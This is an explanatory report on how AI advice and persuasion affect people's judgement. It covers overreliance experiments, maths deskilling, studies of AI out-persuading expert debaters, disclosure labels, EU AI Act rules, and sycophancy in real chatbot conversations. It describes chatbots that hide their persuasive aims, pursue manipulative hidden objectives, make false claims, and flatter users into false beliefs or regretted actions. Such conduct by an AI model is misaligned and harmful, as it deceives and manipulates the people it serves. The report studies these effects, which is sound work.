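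Relying on the AI could be sensible delegation even though its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue otherwise, but whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what one knows about it. Someone who has often had good answers about films from chatbots has some reason to think that she now knows the colour of the uniform, and these participants had no indication that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when AI advice is usually correct. If the advice were usually correct, many of those who stopped would do so because they had learned the answer.

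The finding still matters for questions an AI has no good basis for answering. If Ruth asks whether her friend's business will survive five years, the right response may be that nobody can tell. An AI that gives her a confident forecast anyway could make her feel the matter is settled.

### Telling a good adviser from a bad one

People might be able to protect themselves by learning which systems deserve their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question.

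The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

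| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was least sure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was least sure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one they had right and were most sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one they had right and were most sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

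With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, because the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The figures for uncertain questions are high partly because people who are nearly guessing change their minds easily. But in the bottom two rows, the assistant argued people out of correct answers they had given with about 95% confidence.

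Participants who had no feedback on the uncertain questions still rated the reliable assistant as wrong less often than the unreliable one, but this didn't affect how much they relied on it. In another experiment, people adopted an AI's answer in 83% of disagreements during their first conversation with it, before it had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and has to be lost. Their participants weren't paid for accuracy, however, and might have been more careful if they had been.

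Ruth will get little feedback of this kind. If her back still hurts in a year, she won't know whether the operation would have helped. If the new business fails, she can blame the chatbot, her friend or the economy. She could test the chatbot on tax law, where she can recognise a mistake, but a good result there wouldn't show that it gives good advice about surgery.

### How often people check in ordinary use

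Laboratory participants may care less about their answers than people who come to a chatbot with questions of their own. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two large collections of real conversations. About 369,000 of these answers made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases.

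That figure doesn't show whether users check enough, because the study didn't measure how many answers were wrong or whether users questioned those answers. It also leaves out users who looked something up elsewhere without saying so. Users who ask "Are you sure?" are only consulting the same system again.

Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because a program that crashes gives immediate feedback.

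The answers often gave users little to check. A word search found phrases that appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of them, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Even allowing for irrelevant phrases that the search picked up, appeals to authority were roughly 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. A person who reads that "studies show" most discs heal by themselves has to think to ask which studies.

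### Learning mathematics with an AI at hand

A student who copies a correct answer from an AI gets full marks but may learn nothing. This harm could occur even if the AI were always right.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On supervised tests, the time college students spent on the two types of problem didn't diverge, so they probably hadn't just become faster at word problems.

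The researchers then looked at whether students could solve the problems on supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). If students had previously got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

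Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains the whole pattern, but it could have two causes. Students may use chatbots during unsupervised tests, which would explain the rise, while something else, such as weaker reading, may make word problems harder for them under supervision. The researchers didn't observe AI use directly, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the researchers also work for the company that owns ALEKS.

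Randomised trials give firmer evidence of cause and effect. Rismanchian and colleagues describe one by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading, but people were less persistent and did worse when they later had to work without it.

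These results concern people who were practising to learn. Ruth doesn't need to become good at diagnosing discs, so she loses little if she never practises it. It would matter more if handing major life decisions to an AI also made people worse at making them, but the mathematics studies can't show whether it does.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 software engineering students who used AI during a semester-long team project, and held focus groups with them. Some students let the AI make design decisions, then found that they couldn't understand the code it had written, and so needed it even more. They described shame, frustration and a loss of interest in their work, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is or whether a hard project without AI would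 have been just as discouraging. But it shows, as a laboratory session of a few minutes can't, how someone can lose the ability to judge a system's work by relying on it.

### Planted errors and systems that are rarely wrong

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film assistant was nearly always wrong. The best systems of late 2026 do far better on questions like these, so the experiments' results may not apply to them.

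The share of a chatbot's errors that people follow isn't enough to measure its overall harm, which also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose people follow 80% of the errors of a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they will adopt 400 mistakes. If another chatbot is wrong once in a hundred answers, they will adopt at most ten mistakes from the same number of answers, even if they never question anything.

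Planting errors does let researchers see what happens when a system fails. Without random assignment, they couldn't tell whether the AI had misled someone or whether both had made the same mistake independently. The results may understate how readily people accept a rare error. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had been right four times in a row, as feedback confirmed, then talked 67% of people out of a correct answer they were sure of. An assistant that had always been wrong did so with 21%. A good record made a later error more persuasive, although four correct answers is a short record and the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the error.

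Rare errors are also hard to learn from. If a system is wrong once in a hundred answers, Ruth would have to check about a hundred to find one mistake, and hundreds more to learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. She would reasonably stop checking long before that. If its remaining mistakes occur mostly on questions that are too hard for her, checking wouldn't help much.

The experiments therefore support the conclusion that people are poor at catching a fluent machine's mistakes without feedback or knowledge of their own, which is narrower than what some of the researchers conclude. Whether this makes people's beliefs worse overall depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The experiments don't address what justifies deference, so they can't settle whether people lose autonomy by deferring to a machine even when it is right.

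### Remedies that researchers have tested

Feedback is the best-supported way to help people catch an AI's mistakes. It helped people recognise bad assistants in the study by Jones and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave found that feedback combined with financial incentives roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. But feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and people often consult a chatbot because they have no such person to ask.

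Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested these on 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI, which produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to consider how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

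Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining the two exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the features that worked best were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chooses such features by asking customers what they like could therefore pick less effective ones.

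The students in the software project found their own remedies. Some had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, or asked it to explain what it had written. Those who regained control also had to learn more about the technology. Some said the course helped by loosening its deadlines and teaching them how to use AI. Cassee and colleagues didn't test these measures separately, but the measures fit the finding that people catch more errors when they know the subject.

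Looking for assumptions is perhaps the most useful of these remedies for Ruth, because it doesn't require medical knowledge. The chatbot's advice to postpone the operation might assume that she can work through the pain, or that her father won't need her help soon. She can judge both better than the chatbot. But Ghosh and colleagues tested the exercise on writing tasks, and nobody knows whether people would still do it carefully after seeing the same prompt every day for a year.

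## Persuasion by highly capable AI

Ruth asked her chatbot for advice, and it had no stake in her decision. But a campaign, charity or company can instruct other systems to persuade users of a particular conclusion. Such a system could change Ruth's mind by arguing better than she can, even if she never meant to defer to it.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

If a recruitment agency ran Ruth's chatbot and earned a fee whenever a user changed jobs, the chatbot could show her accurate figures on how many people are glad they left large firms for small ones. It could tell her, falsely, that her firm is about to cut jobs. Or it could keep bringing up her father's illness until she was frightened of wasting her own life.

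All three are attempts to persuade her, in the broad sense of changing her attitudes or behaviour through communication. Only the first gives her a sound reason to weigh. The second is deception, which means deliberately giving someone a false belief. The third is manipulation, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often by hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotion to bypass careful thought.

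Deception and manipulation damage autonomy in different ways. Manipulation interferes with Ruth's reasoning. If the chatbot deceives her, she may still reason well, but from false claims that someone invented to steer her. If the chatbot were only mistaken about the job cuts, she would be just as misinformed, but nobody would be using her mistake to control her.

The case is harder to judge when the chatbot's aim is hidden. Suppose every figure is accurate and the chatbot applies no emotional pressure, but it never mentions the fee or the figures that favour staying. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on philosophical work in which covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed. Ruth can weigh each reason she hears, but she can't allow for the one-sided selection because she doesn't know about it. On Christman's theory, it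 would matter whether she felt alienated from her decision once she learned about the fee. Much of the experimental evidence concerns a similar case, in which a chatbot uses facts to argue for one side without disclosing its goal.

### Early comparisons with people

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared persuasion by language models and by humans. On average the two differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But the results varied widely between studies, and several tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 with a single short message. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

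Two of the seven studies used live conversations, and both found an advantage for the machine. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

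*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money for convincing them to choose a particular answer, whether right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task without pay. Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.

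| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude thus helped people more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and harmed them more when it didn't. Its lead over humans was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question. After people had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice less often (60.5%, down from 72.6%). Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans, though it was better at misleading people.

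Jones and colleagues ran experiments on feedback with both AI and human advisers. They found that a helpful track record made an AI more persuasive but had no such effect for a human. People seem to give more weight to track record when judging a machine than when judging a person.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding its purpose. But they had agreed to take part in a study, and many other voters would close the chat.

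### Debaters, canvassers and fundraisers

None of these studies tested machines against the best human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the experiments used online text conversations about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human, without being told which. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

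| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies they wanted to argue for, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then used more facts in their arguments but did not become reliably more persuasive. None of the human persuaders in these experiments was reliably better than the AI.

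In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI therefore affected what people did with their money as well as what they told a researcher, though they had only £1 to give.

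These systems are therefore superhuman at persuading strangers in short text conversations, but not necessarily at persuasion in general. The experiments didn't test people who already trusted their persuader, as Ruth might trust a friend or a doctor. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. If they would, Ruth, who talks to her chatbot every week, would be more exposed than a participant in a single session.

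### Why the machine wins

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of these claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver.

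*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, pointed the same way. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. On average the models changed opinions by about 9 points out of 100. In two direct comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Of the instructions given to the models, telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (sympathetic, extended conversation).

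Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Claude sounded more certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and this partly accounted for its success in their quiz. But the AIs that beat the debaters used fewer such words than the humans did, so a confident style can't explain their lead.

More claims persuade more people, but the experiments can't separate three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But listeners may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing any of them, which would be much worse for epistemic independence.

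### Personal details

Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person, but tailoring had almost no effect in the larger study, although the result from Salvi and colleagues seems to support the worry. In the larger study, models that knew a participant's opinions, and in some versions also their demographic details, were only 0.43 points more persuasive than models that didn't. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

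The estimate of 0.43 points deserves more weight because it comes from many more people and several methods of personalising. The 81% increase in odds is very imprecise, compatible with anything from 26% to 161%. Tailoring may also have been more useful because the debates were short, and GPT-4 had to select its points to fit a sentence or two at each stage.

Even so, persuasion on political issues may be a poor guide to persuasion on personal decisions, which depend more on a person's circumstances. In the stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, fitting the arguments to people's circumstances did change their rankings.

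### Whether it matters who is speaking

If social responses explain AI's persuasive power, people should be swayed more by a source that seems human. Researchers can test this by attaching different labels to the same words. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, written by GPT-4o. They told some participants that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages increased support by about 10 points on average. The AI label made the message about one point less persuasive than the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

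*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested a conversation instead of a single message. An AI argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. The researchers introduced it either as an AI or as an "expert", and gave it either a neutral or a human-like style. Beliefs weakened by similar amounts in every version. Some participants who were told to expect an expert suspected they were talking to a machine, but excluding them didn't change the result.

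In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it comes from a rival country. They introduced the same chatbot to 403 American adults as either "DiscoveryAI", from the United States, or "ZhengheAI", from China. People expected ZhengheAI to be less honest and well-meaning, though no less competent, but it changed their opinions just as much.

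Other experiments found that labels do matter, but some measured what people thought of a message rather than whether it changed their views. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated comments containing logical fallacies as more logical with a human label (3.35 on average) than with an AI label (2.48). People who think less of an argument because a machine wrote it may still move toward its conclusion. This resembles the gap between trust and reliance in the advice experiments.

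The studies that varied a message's labelled source also help to separate persuasion from deference. If people were deferring to the source, changing the label should change how far their opinions shift, but participants' opinions mostly shifted by the same amount whatever the label. The results are therefore better evidence that machines can produce convincing arguments than that people defer to machines.

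### Knowing what the persuader wants

People care more about a persuader's purpose than about whether it is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had been told to hide its persuasive goal. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

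| What participants saw | Average change towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI, so the AI label added little. People who also saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. About half of the chatbot's influence thus depended on people not knowing what it had been instructed to do. The experiment is close to Christman's test, except that people learned of the instructions before the conversation rather than afterwards.

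Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed warning. Their 488 participants sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, and some used an interface that pointed out the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective. The interface's designers knew that the AI was manipulative, an advantage that real users may lack.

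Suspicion can also make people reject good arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, some of whom first read that it was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, even though it was defending the view of most academic economists. This also shows that the source can matter when people have a specific reason to distrust it. A warning is useful to Ruth if it helps her judge an argument better, but a general dislike of the company behind the chatbot could keep her from correcting her mistakes.

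### Convincing arguments for false conclusions

It is partly reassuring that AI persuades people mostly through facts and arguments, since changing one's mind after learning something relevant is no loss of autonomy. If the same facts would have persuaded someone coming from a human, the machine has no special power over her. Such conversations can also help people give up false beliefs, as some of Boissin's participants did.

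But people need a way to tell true claims from false ones, and in these conversations they mostly had none. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants whose persuader made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

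In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that fact-checkers would rate as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be why it persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But in a fast conversation full of claims, false ones apparently don't make a persuader much less effective either.

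*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, develops this worry into a general argument. It claims that AI will probably become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that technical problems in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. It concludes that if highly persuasive arguments from these systems become common, we lose our warrant for beliefs we form through argument, because we face what philosophers call an undercutting defeater.

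An undercutting defeater removes the reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but the way it looks is no longer a reason to think so. Finding an argument convincing is normally some evidence for its conclusion, because good arguments convince people more often than bad ones. That evidence is undercut if the argument comes from a machine that is almost as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. If a debater's arguments convince Ruth 60% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong, and she starts out thinking his conclusion is as likely to be true as false, finding him convincing should raise her estimate to 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. If a machine convinces her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, the same calculation gives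 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, even if she feels thoroughly convinced.

Today's systems are far from that point on questions that people know something about. As a rough check, in the quiz results from Liu and colleagues, people working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Claude removed about 41% of those errors when it argued for the truth (12.2 of 29.8 points) and about 22% of the correct answers when it argued for falsehoods (15.1 of 70.2 points), so truth had an advantage of nearly two to one. The figures for human persuaders were 26% and 11%, a slightly larger advantage, but the difference from Claude could easily be due to chance. These are net changes from a quiz with two possible answers, using a model that is now old. They suggest that being convinced by Claude was still evidence that it was right, though not strong evidence.

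The argument's premises also need qualifying. Machines already persuade better than the experts they were tested against, but their lead in the debating experiments depended on speed and volume. Ruth can remove that advantage by asking for one argument at a time and coming back the next day. About 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. In the comparison with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Imperfect truthfulness can't be enough to undermine every argument a machine makes, because the same standard would undermine every argument made by politicians and lawyers.

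A defeater also applies only when someone believes an argument because it is persuasive. If the chatbot shows Ruth that her new salary wouldn't cover her mortgage, she can do the sum herself, so the chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't matter. The danger is greatest for long arguments built on facts she can't check, from a source whose aims she doesn't know. Being convinced by such an argument should count for little, and she would do better to look for an opposing case or a source with a record she can examine. Distrusting all arguments would protect her from false conclusions, but she would also lose a good way of discovering that she was wrong.

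### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and carry a similar risk of harm.

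Ordinary persuasion remains legal, however skilled the persuader is. If the recruitment agency's chatbot invented job cuts and Ruth gave up a secure salary as a result, the ban might well apply. It would less clearly apply if the chatbot told her only true things but did not mention the fee. Changing someone's opinion on a policy by hidden means may not cause the kind of harm needed for the ban to apply.

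A separate rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of notice made no practical difference in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people. A chatbot would then have to disclose its objective. Because a company could lie, they argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

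## Attachment, flattery and personal decisions in long-term use

In most of these experiments, the persuader had a few minutes with a stranger. Over months of use, a chatbot could change things that one conversation can't, such as whom Ruth asks first when she has a problem and whether she forms her own view before asking.

Even a single conversation about a personal matter seems to affect what people do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a topic such as their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The advice didn't improve people's well-being. Both figures are self-reported,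 and they may include people who already meant to do what the advice recommended, such as seeing a doctor. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, to find out how often real conversations put people's judgement at risk. They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the person's own, and actions against the person's own values. If the chatbot assured Ruth that her colleagues were plotting against her, it would distort her beliefs. If she let it decide whether leaving her manager was disloyal, its value judgement could replace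 hers. If she sent a resignation letter exactly as the chatbot wrote it, she might express anger she didn't feel.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what she did next, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for harm. They compare this to a doctor's potential to harm a patient, which comes from controlling access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about her health. Harm occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her interests. The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

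| Type of harm | What creates the potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms unfounded beliefs or invents information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

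The averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude were about programming, which carried little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. Ruth's questions about her back and her job therefore carry more risk than the average conversation.

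The chatbot confirmed what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods outright, which was rare. For example, it treated technical glitches as proof of surveillance, and users then built on each confirmation. In conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some came back full of regret and said things like "it wasn't me". In effect, they had applied Christman's test and found that the action wasn't their own. But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret, so a test that relies on people's own objections would miss many of the worst cases, much as Benson argued.

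### People who treat the chatbot as a master

Sharma's team also looked for conditions that might make harm more likely. One was what they call authority projection, where a user places the chatbot's judgement above her own. In the mildest form, a user calls it the expert on a particular subject. In the most severe cases, users addressed it as "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for routine decisions and described themselves as its servants. Across the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated the chatbot as an expert, mentor or adviser.

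Some of the "Master" conversations involved role play, and the classifier also picked up users who wanted the chatbot to call *them* master. The category therefore overstates how many people sincerely submit to a machine. Even so, it was much rarer than vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About one conversation in 300 involved severe vulnerability.

Still, the pattern bears on both halves of the argument about autonomy, since attachment is a social response and authority projection resembles the belief that the machine knows best. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm became more common as either authority projection or emotional attachment increased. Of the four conditions the researchers measured, these two had the strongest associations with signs of actual harm. The study doesn't report whether the two together were worse than the sum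 of their separate effects. A person in crisis may also be more inclined to attachment, submission and rash action at once.

### The rise over time and what transcripts miss

Claude's ordinary conversations aren't kept long enough to reveal a trend, so the researchers studied more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated conversations.

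Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for harm, and to those with signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, probably because many of those signs were expressions of regret. A company that trains its models on such ratings could reward them for misleading people in ways people enjoy.

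The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice turned out badly. This is plausible, but the figures could also be too high. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Even a low rate of false alarms can considerably inflate the count of something that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

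The transcripts also lack a comparison with what would have happened without the AI. Ruth's sister might also have called Ruth's manager toxic, and a friend might have drafted the same letter. Each conversation was analysed on its own, so if a user asked the AI to make one small decision a day for a year, each request would look harmless. Randomised experiments can supply the missing comparison.

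### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, was the most common mechanism in the Claude conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases in which the forum had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

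The researchers then measured the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

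People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this intention, stated after one conversation, which is much weaker than the dependence of someone who can't decide without asking a chatbot.

The comparison chatbot was critical rather than neutral, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The experiments therefore show that the side a chatbot takes matters, but they don't show that a flattering chatbot makes people more self-righteous than consulting nobody would.

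Making the reply warm and human-like did not affect how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a human had written it didn't either, although they trusted the supposed human more. This fits the earlier experiments in which friendliness and labels changed attitudes more than decisions. People who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly influenced by its flattery, and some participants called the chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. A reputation for impartiality may do more than a friendly tone to make flattery persuasive, though the researchers measured perceived objectivity and didn't vary it.

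### Training a model to be warm

Friendliness and agreement are hard to separate when training a model, so a friendly manner may not be harmless even if only agreement affects people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then further trained five models on the rewritten answers. They asked the original and warmer models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

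The warm versions made mistakes more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests might not notice the problem.

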